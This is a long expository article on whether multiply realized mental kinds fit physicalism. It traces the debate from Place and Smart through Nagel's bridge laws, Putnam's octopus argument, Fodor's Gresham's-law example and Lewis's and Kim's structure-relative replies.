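# Multiple realization and physicalism: can mental kinds with many physical realizers fit a physicalism stated as a relation between theories?

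## Mind, brain and reduction around 1960

Multiple realization is the claim that one kind of mental state, such as pain, occurs in creatures or systems that are physically different. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s over how it fits with physicalism and reductionism. Physicalism is the thesis that everything either is physical or ultimately depends on something physical. Reductionism about the sciences is the thesis that psychology, biology and the other sciences lead back, in principle, to physics. The word "reduce" comes from the Latin for bringing back, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains, and whatever a thing reduces to is in some sense more basic than the thing itself.

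Each of the three claims looks plausible alone. Physiologists have found no non-physical ingredient at work in a nervous system. Physicists brought heat under mechanics, and chemistry has gone a long way in the same direction. It would be odd to deny that a bird feels pain merely because its brain differs from a human one. But if reducing psychology means pairing each mental kind with one physical kind, and pain goes with one physical kind in people and another in birds, the three claims conflict. For decades, philosophers usually responded by giving up reduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes a long consensus, dating from about 1970, that the reduction of psychology must be false.

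Whether all three can be true depends largely on what reduction and physicalism mean. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, restates physicalism as a relation between whole theories. Roughly, if two parts of the world differ empirically according to psychology or any other science outside physics, they also differ empirically according to physics. Gyenis argues that this view is compatible with multiple realization and still deserves the name physicalism. The proposal responds to a debate whose terms go back to a few works published between 1956 and 1961.

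### Kinds, tokens and realization

In this debate, a kind is a class about which some science can generalize. Pain is a candidate because psychologists can say what usually causes it and what people usually do about it, whereas no science generalizes about the class of things that happened on a Tuesday. Philosophers often say "type" instead of "kind" and contrast types with tokens, which are particular instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of the string 1 1 2, which contains two types and three tokens.

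One form of physicalism, type identity, is the claim that each mental kind is identical to some physical kind. Another, token physicalism, is the claim that each particular mental event is a physical event, whether or not mental kinds are physical kinds. If two people share a belief, their mental states are two tokens of one mental type. Type identity requires both tokens to be physical events of the same physical type, while token physicalism allows them to be physical events of quite different types.

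The word "realization" entered the discussion with functionalism, the theory that a state is a pain because of its place in a network of causes and effects. Damage to the body causes pain, and pain causes wincing, the belief that one is in pain and the wish that it would stop. A functional description doesn't specify what the system is made of. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a concrete system realizes the description when its own states stand in the matching relations to one another, as the movement of electrons through a pocket calculator realizes an algorithm. Metaphysicians still dispute exactly what the relation is, but a looser notion is enough for most of the arguments, on which realization is the relation between a higher-level state and the physical state that makes it occur in a given system.

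Multiple realization means that a higher-level kind has relevantly different physical realizers, while multiple realizability means only that it could have them. Comparative neuroscience provides evidence about which realizers exist, whereas robots and Martians with green slime for brains are at most evidence about which are possible. How much a mere possibility proves depends on one's view of identity. Having a mass of one kilogram is the same property as having a mass of about 2.2 pounds, and nothing could have one without the other. If pain is claimed to be identical to a brain state in this necessary way, a single possible case of pain without that brain state refutes the claim. If the identity is claimed only as a contingent fact about our world, the critic needs an actual counterexample, or at least one that the laws of nature allow.

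Another relation that recurs throughout is supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. Gyenis gives the example of two boxes of gas at the same pressure, volume and temperature. The gases have the same description in thermodynamics but not in statistical mechanics, which describes the particles, since the particles in the two boxes presumably move differently. But two gases that are alike in every particle never differ in temperature or any other thermodynamic property, so the thermodynamic state supervenes on the state of the particles.

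If the mental supervenes on the physical, two people who are physically alike in every respect must also be mentally alike. People who are mentally alike can still differ physically, so supervenience is compatible with multiple realization. It is also a rather weak claim, because it does not explain why the mental and the physical vary together, and a dualist who believes that strict natural laws tie every sensation to a brain state could accept a version of it.

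### The identity theory of Place and Smart

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place proposed that sensation, mental imagery and conscious experience generally are processes in the brain, a view that philosophers would later challenge by appealing to multiple realization. He accepted the behaviourists' analysis of believing, remembering, wanting and intending as dispositions to behave, but thought the conscious states resisted it.

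The standard objection at the time was logical. Talk of pains and talk of brains mean different things, and people described their pains long before anyone knew what a brain does, so how could the two be one? Place replied that "is" does more than one job. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. "His table is an old packing case" is true as well, but only because somebody looked. "Consciousness is a process in the brain" belongs with the packing case, though it is general where the remark about the table concerns one object. Place compared it with "lightning is a motion of electric charges", and called it "a reasonable scientific hypothesis". (The example that philosophers now reach for, "water is H2O", has the same form: a discovery about what something is, which no dictionary could have supplied.)

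A regular correlation is not enough to establish such an identity. The tides vary regularly with the phases of the moon, but a tide is not a phase of the moon. Place's test was whether the scientific account directly explains the ordinary observations. Lightning passes because charges moving through the atmosphere produce the visual stimulation that makes people report a flash, whereas the moon acts on the sea and not on the person measuring it. Consciousness would pass if physiologists could explain a subject's introspective reports by what happens in his brain.

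Smart (1959) made the claim stricter in *Sensations and Brain Processes*. He held that sensations are identical with brain processes in the same sense that 7 is identical with the smallest prime greater than 5, except that the identity of sensations with brain processes is contingent. Smart thought that calling the two correlated would concede too much, because "You cannot correlate something with itself." A correlated sensation would be something extra, and peculiar laws would be needed to connect it to configurations of billions of neurons. Smart found such laws unbelievable.

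Smart also corrected Place on how empirical the hypothesis is. Experiments can settle whether sensations are processes in the brain or in the heart, and the evidence clearly favors the brain. But no conceivable experiment could settle whether sensations are brain processes or non-physical by-products of brain processes. Smart compared the dualist to Philip Gosse, the Victorian naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 B.C. with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence refutes Gosse's view, and only parsimony counts against it. Smart thought parsimony counted overwhelmingly against dualism too.

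Some of Smart's formulations are compatible with token physicalism. He writes that a report of an ache is a report of something that "happens to be a brain process", which leaves open whether it is the same sort of process every time. But his argument from parsimony gives him a reason to go further and identify each mental kind with a physical kind. If aches are one sort of brain process in one creature and a different sort in another, we can ask why those processes in particular are aches, and the answer looks like one of the extra laws that Smart wanted to eliminate. Identifying aches with a single physical kind removes that question, but the theory then fails if there is no such kind.

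### The sciences as levels

Place and Smart were concerned with sensations. In 1958, between their two papers, Oppenheim and Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* set out a wider programme, proposing that all of science might one day reduce to a single discipline. It arranged the objects of science in six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things, and social groups. Everything above the lowest level divides completely into parts on the level below. A "micro-reduction" takes place when the theory of the parts can explain what the theory of the wholes explains.

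They granted that nobody would explain even the simplest psychological regularity directly from subatomic physics. The reduction would instead proceed in steps, from psychology to the behaviour of neurons, from neurons to biochemistry, and from molecules to atoms. Because reduction is transitive, completing every step would reduce psychology to physics, even if the direct calculation remained hopelessly impractical.

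They offered this as a working hypothesis and supported it with past successes of very uneven quality. The strongest were at the lower levels, above all Watson and Crick's structure of DNA, published five years earlier, which explained how cells could copy their genetic information. For psychology they cited Donald Hebb's theory of the brain and the nerve nets of McCulloch and Pitts, idealized networks of on-off neurons that can carry out logical operations. Oppenheim and Putnam called the resulting explanations of memory and learning "more or less hypothetical". They did count one classical law of psychology as already reduced, the Weber-Fechner law, which relates the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus. They thought reduction had advanced least at the top level, social groups.

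Oppenheim and Putnam's definition of reduction requires the lower theory to explain every observation that the higher theory explains, and to be at least as well systematized, allowing for how much more it explains. It does not require a lower-level counterpart to each higher-level term. Where no counterpart exists, they wrote, scientists can simply use the lower theory in place of the higher one. On that definition, psychology could reduce to neuroscience without pain matching any one neural kind. Putnam did not press this point nine years later, when he used the octopus's pain to argue against the identity theory.

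### Nagel's model and the ideal gas

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel set out the more demanding model of reduction that most later writers have had in mind. On this model, a theory reduces to another when its laws can be deduced from the other's laws. Often the reduced theory contains a term, such as "temperature", that the reducing theory lacks. The deduction then fails, because the conclusion of a valid argument does not normally contain a descriptive term that is absent from the premises. Nagel therefore set two formal conditions. Connectability requires added assumptions that link the missing term to terms of the reducing theory. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory and these assumptions. Later philosophers called the linking assumptions bridge laws.

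His main example is the ideal gas law. Suppose N molecules, each of mass m, move in a cubical box of side L and volume V. They are perfectly elastic, negligibly small, and exert forces on one another only when they collide. These collisions do not change the result, so the calculation can ignore them. The textbook derivation is as follows.

- A molecule moving towards one wall with velocity component v bounces back and transfers momentum 2mv to the wall. It returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L, and its contribution to the pressure is that force divided by the area L², which is mv²/V.
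- Adding up all the molecules gives P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where the angle brackets mark an average.
- The molecules favour no direction, so the average of v² along one direction is a third of the average squared speed. Writing E for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, half of m times the average squared speed, the result is PV = (2/3)NE.

So far everything is mechanics plus a statistical assumption about how the molecules are distributed. The gas law, which experimenters had established by heating and compressing gases, is PV = NkT, where T is absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Nagel works with a fixed mass of gas and absorbs N into his symbols.) The two equations have pressure and volume in common, and Nagel saw firm grounds for taking "pressure" in the same sense in both sciences. They differ on the right-hand side, where one has energy and the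 other temperature. The bridge law closes that gap:

E = (3/2)kT

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the mean kinetic energy E of a molecule is (3/2)kT, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Substituting (3/2)kT for E in the mechanical equation completes the derivation of the gas law.

Deriving the gas law this way may seem too easy, because the bridge law came from comparing the two equations. Nagel agreed that physicists would have little reason to be impressed if the gas law were the kinetic theory's only result. But if the molecules have some size and attract one another, the theory also yields van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better. It also fixes the number of molecules in a given quantity of gas, and the value agrees with those from Brownian motion and from crystals.

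The bridge law linking temperature T to the mean kinetic energy E of molecules does not follow from the meanings of the words, since people who know what it is for milk to be at 10°C may never have heard of molecules. Redefining "temperature" as mean kinetic energy would not help, because the law to be derived concerns temperature in the old sense, and someone would still have to show that the two senses are connected. Nagel declined to say in general whether the bridge law is a convention or a factual hypothesis. If it is the theory's only link with measurement, no experiment can test it and it works as a stipulation. Once other links exist, through viscosity or heat flow for instance, physicists can calculate E without a thermometer and check whether it is proportional to T.

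The derivation also does not settle whether the bridge law states a correlation or an identity, because the algebra needs only that the two quantities always go together in the stated proportion. As written, the equation reads as a correlation. Place's test favours identity, at least for gases, because faster molecules striking a thermometer explain why the mercury rises, much as moving charges explain the reported flash. Smart's reasoning favours it too, since a temperature merely correlated with molecular motion would be one more thing for physics to account for. Either reading meets Nagel's requirements, and when he discussed headaches he asked for less than the identity theorists did. He held that reducing that part of psychology would mean stating the physical, chemical and physiological conditions under which headaches occur, and that this would not make them illusory.

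If a bridge law states that a creature has a headache if and only if it is in brain state B, then "is in brain state B" can replace "has a headache" in every law of psychology. If it states only that whatever is in state B has a headache, the replacement fails, and Nagel noted that the laws of the reduced science then do not in general follow from those of the reducing science. The two-way law requires one physical condition that is present in every headache and absent otherwise. Fodor's 1974 attack on bridge laws began with the claim that such a condition is unlikely to be found.

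## The argument from multiple realization: Putnam in 1967 and Fodor in 1974

In 1967, Putnam asked in *The Nature of Mental States* (first published as "Psychological Predicates") what single physical condition could accompany every pain. He accepted most of what Place and Smart had said about the logic of identity, and like Smart he thought an identity preferable to a correlation. But he thought it very unlikely, on empirical grounds, that one brain state accompanies every pain, and he offered another hypothesis.

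### One state for every creature in pain

Putnam took a brain state to be a physical-chemical state, since brain-state theorists never mentioned any other sort. Anyone who identifies pain with such a state must find one that every creature in pain is in, whether it has the brain of a mammal, a reptile or an octopus, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain can ever be in. Putnam wrote that before we can even entertain the idea that the state is pain, it must be certain as a matter of natural law that any extraterrestrial capable of pain will have it too.

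Putnam granted that evolution everywhere in the universe might converge on one physical correlate of pain, though he called this "an ambitious hypothesis". Similar convergence has occurred in the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which evolved separately and from different kinds of cells but have virtually identical structures.

The brain-state theory is more ambitious still because it covers every psychological state, so a critic doesn't need to refute its account of pain. If hunger occurs in both mammals and octopuses but has a different physical-chemical correlate in each, then, in Putnam's words, "the brain-state theory has collapsed". Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists, but he did not produce one. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, object that he rests a philosophical conclusion on an armchair prediction about biology. The objection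 is fair, although Putnam presented his view as the more plausible of two empirical hypotheses and not as a proof.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument into a form that most later writers have used:

1. At least some mental kinds can have distinct physical kinds as their realizers.
2. If a mental kind can have distinct physical kinds as its realizers, it is not identical to any one of them.
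3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is less damaging than it looks. The obvious loophole is in the words "any one". Suppose hunger goes with state A in mammals and state B in octopuses. The identity theorist could define "A or B" as a single physical-chemical state and identify hunger with that. Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc and said it "does not have to be taken seriously". He gave no further argument, but presumably he objected because, if any list of states can count as one state, no discovery about octopuses could count against the identity theory. What Place had called a scientific hypothesis could then no longer be refuted by evidence.

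In the passage on octopuses, Putnam needed only the claim that pain is unlikely to be correlated with exactly one physical-chemical state, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. The passage does not use the notion of realization, which he introduced with the theory he proposed instead.

### Pain as a functional state

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and he explained functional states using machine tables. A machine table lists the machine's output and next state for each combination of current state and input. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, describes a machine with two states, here called A and B, that receives a series of 1s and reports whether the number received so far is odd or even.

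| | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a 1 | Says "Odd" and goes into B | Says "Even" and goes into A |

If the machine starts in A and receives three 1s, it outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd" and ends in B. The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of. Being in A is nothing more than being in the first of two states such that a 1 received in the first produces "Odd" and a move to the second, and a 1 received in the second produces "Even" and a move back to the first. A builder could make the machine from gears and pulleys, so that a mechanical state realizes A, or from circuits, so that an electronic state does. A can't be identical to the mechanical state, because the electronic machine can be in A too. Block thinks this gives functionalists a strong case against identifying thinking with a brain state.

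If realization requires only a pairing of physical states with table states, too many things count as realizers. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. We can pair the water's condition at the first shout with A, its condition at the second with B, and the heat it gives off with the words "odd" and "even". By this standard, the bucket realizes a machine that tracks whether the number of shouts is odd or even. Block replies that a realizer must also satisfy the table's conditionals for inputs that never came, and we have no reason to think the bucket would.

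For organisms, Putnam used the more flexible probabilistic automaton, in which the table gives probabilities for the next state and the output. He defined a "Description" of a system as a true statement that the system has states related as a given table specifies. His hypothesis about pain had four clauses.

1. All organisms capable of feeling pain are probabilistic automata.
2. Each of them has at least one Description of a certain kind.
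3. None of them divides into parts that separately have Descriptions of that kind.
4. For each such Description there is a set of sensory inputs, and the organism is in pain when and only when it is receiving some of them.

The first clause is empty, as Putnam admitted, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. The third prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain. Most of the content is in the second and fourth, which he could only sketch. The organism must have something like an ordering of preferences, must be able to learn from experience, and must have sensors that normally signal damage to the body or dangerous temperatures and pressures. The inputs that count for pain come from these sensors, and the organism must strongly disfavour receiving them. On this account, pain is the condition of receiving inputs that play a certain part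 in the whole organization, rather than one of the states listed in the table, such as A or B.

Putnam preferred the functional hypothesis to the brain-state theory mainly because we identify hunger, thirst and pain in other animals by how they behave. Similar behaviour gives some reason to expect similar functional organization and a much weaker reason to expect similar chemistry. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it did not seek out drink and stop drinking once satisfied, so any animal we count as thirsty will already have roughly the right organization. The functional hypothesis therefore has an advantage partly because of how we classify the cases. Putnam called the likeness between species an artifact of how we identify the states. A physiologist could reply that a classification based on behaviour will of course fit behaviour better than it fits neurons.

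Putnam also distinguished his view from behaviourism. Two animals with cut motor nerves have the same actual and potential behaviour, because neither can do anything. If one also has cut pain fibres, only the other can feel pain, and their functional states differ.

Functionalism is not a form of physicalism. Putnam pointed out that a system consisting of a body and a soul could be a probabilistic automaton. In Block's terms, functionalism explains what all pains have in common but leaves open what the creatures that have them are made of. Most functionalists have been physicalists anyway, and Block notes that they can add the requirement that the realizing states be physical.

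### Plastic brains, convergent evolution and machines

In 1972 the case against type identity still rested mostly on a conjecture about octopuses. In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) collected three kinds of consideration against type identity.

The psychologist Karl Lashley held that many different brain structures can serve a given psychological function. Block and Fodor conceded that this general doctrine was open to dispute, but they thought the nervous system was plainly flexible enough to support multiple realization. For example, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people, but right-handed people who suffer brain damage early in life can develop it in the right. If that is the same psychological capacity on a different neural basis, multiple realization occurs within one species, and the argument for it does not need examples from other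 animals.

Their second consideration was convergent evolution, which Putnam had raised as a possible rescue for the identity theory but which Block and Fodor used against it. Unrelated animals facing the same problem often evolve similar bodies or behaviour through quite different physiology. Block and Fodor suggested that the same may be true of the animals' psychology, and they saw no particular reason to suppose that pain in humans has much physiology in common with pain in remotely related species. Convergence on similar function supports multiple realization only where the underlying structures stay different, and in Putnam's example, the octopus eye, the structures had converged too. How often each outcome occurs is a question for comparative neuroscience.

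The third consideration was machines. If psychological terms could apply to artifacts, it seems likely that for any proposed pairing of a mental state with a physical state, someone could build a machine that resembles the organism psychologically but lacks the physical state. This argument establishes at most multiple realizability, and it will not persuade anyone who denies that artifacts could have minds.

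Block and Fodor argued that nobody had evidence for a one-to-one correspondence between mental and physical states, and so nobody was entitled to a philosophical theory that required one. Such a correspondence might still be found, so their arguments didn't refute the theory, and they didn't claim to have refuted it.

Block and Fodor also considered the disjunctive reply, which Putnam had dismissed. On this reply, each mental kind has a list of physical states, and a creature is in the mental state exactly when it is in one of the states on the list. They doubted that each mental kind would have its own list, since almost any type of physical state might realize almost any mental state in some system. Even if the lists were distinct, the match between list and mental kind might be accidental, and they could not see why an accidental match would be philosophically interesting.

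Their third objection was that such lists can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that a pattern of firing F realizes pain but not hunger on one occasion, and hunger but not pain on another. F must then be on both the list for pain and the list for hunger. Since being in any state on a list is enough for being in the corresponding mental state, whoever is in F is both in pain and hungry, which contradicts the supposition. Adding times and places to the entries (F on Tuesday in this animal) would avoid the contradiction, but the result would no longer look like a law.

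This objection works only against lists of local states. Block's later essay shows why with an example in which one type of transistor may do different jobs in different machines. A list that mentions only the transistor doesn't distinguish these jobs, but a physical description of the whole machine can do so without mentioning dates.

Block and Fodor shared Putnam's opposition to type identity but thought that machine tables were the wrong model for the mind. An automaton is in only one table state at a time, whereas a person can think and feel at once. Table states also differ whenever their likely outputs differ. If one person's most probable response to a stubbed toe is "damn" and another's is "darn", their pains count as different kinds of state, and so do all the states that can lead to those pains. Finally, a table lists only finitely many states, but there seems to be no limit to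 the beliefs a person could in principle have (that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on).

A functionalist can give up machine tables and keep the broader idea that a mental state's causal role makes it what it is. Block and Fodor raised a worry that applies to the broader idea too. A state might have all the relations that pain has and yet feel like nothing, and it seemed to them totally unacceptable to call that state pain. Putnam himself eventually gave up functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 1988 he was arguing that one mental kind can occur in systems that are in different computational states, which is his old argument applied to computational states instead of physical ones.

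### Fodor's argument against reduction

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, moved the dispute from mental states to sciences. His subtitle, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", inverts the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's paper. Fodor thought that philosophers wanted the special sciences, which are all the sciences other than physics, to reduce to physics because they had confused two claims. The first is that physics is general, meaning that every event that falls under a law of any science is a physical event and also falls under the laws of physics. The second is that the theories of every science reduce to physical theories. Fodor accepted the first claim and argued that it does not support the second.

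His account of reduction is a compressed version of Nagel's. Take a law of some special science, where the arrow means roughly "brings about":

(1) S₁x → S₂x

To reduce it, one needs two bridge laws that connect its terms with terms of physics,

(2a) S₁x ⇄ P₁x
(2b) S₂x ⇄ P₂x

and a law of physics that connects those terms with each other:

(3) P₁x → P₂x

If an S₁ event occurs, it is a P₁ event by (2a). By (3) it brings about a P₂ event, which is an S₂ event by (2b). So (1) follows. A science reduces when all its laws reduce.

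Fodor next asked what the double arrow in (2) means. If it marks only a lawful correlation, a dualist about events could accept every bridge law, since a psychological event might always accompany a physical one without being physical itself. For reduction to entail physicalism, (2a) must be read as an identity between events, so that every event of something's being S₁ is identical to some event of its being P₁, and conversely. Read this way, the bridge laws entail token physicalism. But reduction also requires that each kind in psychology or economics correspond by law to a kind in physics.

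Fodor used "kind" to mean, more or less, what a law mentions. He conceded that this explains the murky notion of a kind by the equally murky notion of a law, and that he did not know how to break out of the circle.

### Wampum, dollar bills and cheques

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the maxim in economics that bad money drives out good. According to Selgin's *Gresham's Law*, it holds where the authorities force people to accept two kinds of money of unequal worth at the same face value. Buyers then pay with the worse money and hoard, export or melt down the better. Medieval and Tudor writers were thinking of debased coins, which contained less silver than older coins of the same denomination.

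Fodor asked what all monetary exchanges have in common physically. Some involve dollar bills, some involve signing a cheque, and some involve strings of wampum, the shell beads that Native Americans and colonists used in trade. He was willing to believe that each exchange has a true description in the vocabulary of physics. But a description that covers them all must be a "wildly disjunctive" list of alternatives, and it would be astonishing if that list named a kind that appears in the laws of physics.

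Gresham's law fits Fodor's notation well. Let S₁ be a situation in which people must take two moneys of unequal worth at the same face value, and let S₂ be the better money's going out of circulation. In place of the bridge law (2a) there is now only a statement like this:

(4) S₁x ⇄ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

The symbol ∨ means "or". P₁ might stand for the physical description of a market with heavy and light silver coins, and P₂ for one with polished and rough shell beads. Real descriptions would also have to cover the traders' brains. S₂ has its own list, which Fodor writes with asterisks. P*₁ might describe heavy coins going into chests or melting pots, and P*₂ polished beads leaving town. If Gresham's law holds without exception, then a law of physics leads from each item on the first list to some item on the second, so that P₁ brings about P*₁, P₂ brings about P*₂, and so on.

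Wampum did behave this way. The University of Notre Dame's *Money Substitutes in New Netherland and Early New York* quotes an ordinance that the Dutch colony issued on 18 April 1641. According to the ordinance, rough, unpolished beads were pouring in from places where they cost half as much. People were paying with nothing else, and the good polished beads were "wholly put out of sight or exported". From May, the colony lowered the official value of the rough beads to five to the stiver, a small Dutch coin, and a month later to six. Polished beads stayed at four.

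The New Amsterdam episode helps Fodor answer a recent criticism. Todorović and Bregant argue that Gresham's law would almost certainly fail for any currency but metal, because only metal coins can be melted down and recast as lighter ones. If so, the law would have one physical realizer, metal, and Fodor's example would not show multiple realization. But nobody melted beads in New Amsterdam, where hoarding and export were enough for the law to hold. Selgin's account also supports Fodor, because it extends the law to paper money. He cites the Continental Congress, which in 1775 declared anyone who refused its bills at their stated value an enemy of the country. This stopped open trading in coin. Money is "bad" in one case because it contains little silver, in another because its surface is rough, and in a third because its holder has no right to exchange the paper for metal. These properties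 have nothing interesting in common physically.

Gresham's law applies less well to cheques, since a seller can usually refuse one and Selgin's conditions then fail. Payments by cheque are still monetary exchanges, though, and Fodor said that anyone who disliked the law could substitute any true generalization of a future economics.

It is tempting to reply that physics has a suitable law after all, namely the one we get by joining up the pieces:

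(6) P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx → P*₁x ∨ P*₂x ∨ … ∨ P*ₙx

Fodor granted that (6) is true if Gresham's law has no exceptions, but denied that it is a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but it doesn't follow that there is a law by which either-sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes either-carbohydrates-or-heat. Someone could insist that there is, but Fodor objected that we could then no longer say that kinds are whatever the laws mention. He called these "not supposed to be knock-down reasons". His argument is most vulnerable here because it depends on a view about which true generalizations are laws, and he had already admitted that he had no independent account of that.

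### From economics to psychology

Fodor thought the same point applied to psychology as to economics. For psychology to reduce to neurology, each psychological kind must match a neurological kind by law. He knew that many psychologists were betting on such matches, and he described departments of "psycho-biology" as an institutionalized gamble, but the only firm data he knew of showed very coarse correspondences. He also argued that if some automaton could have the psychology of an organism, equivalent automata could be made of practically any material, and no neurological kind would cover them. He joked that no one had meant the unity of science to be refuted by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written some of the first problem-solving computer programs.

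Putnam and Fodor drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Putnam concluded that pain is not a brain state, but not that psychology resists reduction. He compared identifying pain with a functional state to ordinary scientific reductions, and he listed among its merits that the laws of psychology would then follow from statements about how organisms are functionally organized. Fodor concluded that psychology does not reduce to neurology or to physics. A reductionist could accept Putnam's conclusion and reject Fodor's, because even if pain and some brain state were distinct properties, a lawful match between them would be enough for reduction as Fodor defined it. The definition that Oppenheim and Putnam had given in 1958 required no physical counterpart for pain at all. Getting from Putnam's conclusion to Fodor's requires a further premise about what reduction involves, which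 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a separate step. Fodor admitted in a note that the view he attacked was stronger than the one many philosophers of science held, though he suspected that the looser versions shared its basic defect.

Fodor remained a physicalist. He argued that if neurologists found a neural event for each pain, but neural events of different kinds for different pains, this would support token physicalism just as well as a one-to-one match between kinds would, as long as the neural events shared whatever properties make them all pains. For Fodor, the main purpose of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences. A physicist could explain those mechanisms for silver coins and for shell beads without finding a physical kind that includes both.

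### The predicate that physics must have

Fodor's argument allows that physics can distinguish monetary exchanges from other events. He wrote that an "immortal econophysicist", looking back when the history of the universe is over, might find a predicate of physics that had in fact applied to all monetary exchanges and to nothing else. If physics is general, he wrote, "then there must be such a predicate". He also accepted that, if token physicalism is true, some physical predicate picks out the class of automata that share a given organism's psychology.

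We can construct the predicate, roughly, by joining the true physical descriptions of all the exchanges with "or". Every exchange satisfies the result, but the predicate must also exclude everything else. An actor who hands over a dollar bill on stage moves the same paper in the same way as a customer in a shop, so a description of only the hand and the bill fits both. One remedy is to include the time and place of each exchange, which always works but yields only a catalogue. The other is to include more of the surroundings and of what led up to the event. That works only if paying and pretending to pay differ physically in some way, in other words if the economic facts supervene on the physical ones. Fodor did not say which remedy he had in mind, although his remark that only "brute enumeration" could convince us of the match suggests the catalogue.

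Fodor denied that a predicate listing the physical forms of all monetary exchanges would be enough for reduction. The list would not name a physical kind. Nor would its match with monetary exchanges be a law, since a law must hold for the exchanges that could have taken place as well as for those that did, and nobody knows what physical condition would cover every possible form of money. So he could consistently grant that physics can have a true description that applies to exactly the monetary exchanges, even if no law of physics mentions them as a group.

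### Why the laws of special sciences have exceptions

Fodor thought his looser picture also explained why the laws of psychology have exceptions, which strict reduction makes puzzling. He assumed that the laws of basic physics hold without exception, and he took it as common knowledge that those of psychology do not. As he put it, "Even where the spirit is willing, the flesh is often weak." Under strict reduction, (1) follows from (2) and (3), so if (1) sometimes fails, one of the others must fail too. If (3) fails, the laws of physics have exceptions, which is possible, but it would be strange for the unity of science to depend on that. If (2) fails, some psychological events do not match the physical events that the bridge laws assign to them, so the bridge laws no longer guarantee that every psychological event is physical.

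Disjunctive bridge statements remove the difficulty. Suppose S₁ has a further realizer, P′, and no law of physics leads from P′ to any realizer of S₂. Whenever P′ realizes S₁, the law linking S₁ to S₂ fails, but every law of physics and every bridge statement still holds. For example, a colonist who meant to keep his polished beads at home might have a seizure in the shop and scatter them over the counter. Economics has no law about seizures, but a neurologist could explain the lapse.

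Some exceptions have to be handled differently. Good coins drove out bad ones among the private mints of gold-rush California and the Italian city-states whose florins and ducats dominated medieval trade. Selgin's explanation is that no authority could force people to accept bad coins at face value. Economists saved the generalization in these cases by stating its conditions more carefully in economic terms, without needing to know what the coins were made of.

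Splitting the kinds, so that economics has a separate kind of money for each physical form of money, would remove the remaining exceptions. The laws of economics would then be as strict as those of physics, but Fodor pointed out that there would be no generalizations left to state. Zenon Pylyshyn later gave an example from psychology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number, and knows that the pedestrian knows it, can predict the next digit. A physiological account of this case would link one way of learning the number and one way of noticing an accident to one set of muscle movements. It would not cover the next pedestrian, who learned the number differently.

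Fodor thought we have sciences such as psychology because the classifications of the sciences cut across one another. Two things that belong to different physical kinds still share indefinitely many properties, and he saw no reason why some of those could not figure in laws. Silver pennies and shell beads have little in common physically, yet with both, people hoard the good ones and spend the bad. On the reductionist view, by contrast, he remarked that we have psychology only because neurons are small and hidden inside the skull, and that we would do neurology instead if brains were on the outside and we knew what to look for.

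## Replies that redraw the kinds, 1969 to 2009

Fodor's case against reduction assumed that a mental kind such as pain must match one physical kind wherever it occurs. A reductionist can keep the demand for an exact match but change the kinds. One option is to narrow the mental kind, so that physiologists look for the physical basis of human pain and of octopus pain separately. Another is to widen the physical kind until it includes every realizer. The philosopher David Lewis chose the narrower kinds in 1969, in his review of the book in which Putnam's paper had first appeared.

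### The winning lottery number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Lewis's lottery example. The statements "there is only one winning lottery number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" are consistent, despite appearances, if there is one winning number per week and 03 won this week and 61 last week. Lewis treated pain in the same way. The identity theorist holds that pain has only one physical realization, yet that realization might be the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stock example) in humans and something else in molluscs. These claims are consistent if the identity theorist means one realization per type of nervous system.

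Putnam had assumed that pain can be identical to a brain state only if that same state occurs in every creature in pain. On Lewis's view, "pain" can pick out different states in different domains, much as "the winning number" picks out different numbers in different weeks. If the winning number is 03 one week and 61 the next, it doesn't follow that the winning number is some third, more abstract thing. Lewis never gave up on reduction, and in *Reduction of Mind* he still describes himself as a "reductive materialist".

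The example shows that the identity theory is consistent with multiple realization, but not how large the domains are. The rules of a lottery assign one number to each week, but nobody has a rule for what counts as one type of nervous system. If two people's brains realize pain differently, "human" is already too broad a domain.

### Reduction one structure at a time

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, put the idea into a logical form. The original identity theory needed a law of the form M ↔ P, where M is a mental state, P is a physical state and the double arrow means "if and only if". Kim placed a condition in front of it:

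S → (M ↔ P)

If something has physical structure S, then it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P. S might be the human nervous system. A separate law, with a different S and P, would cover reptiles.

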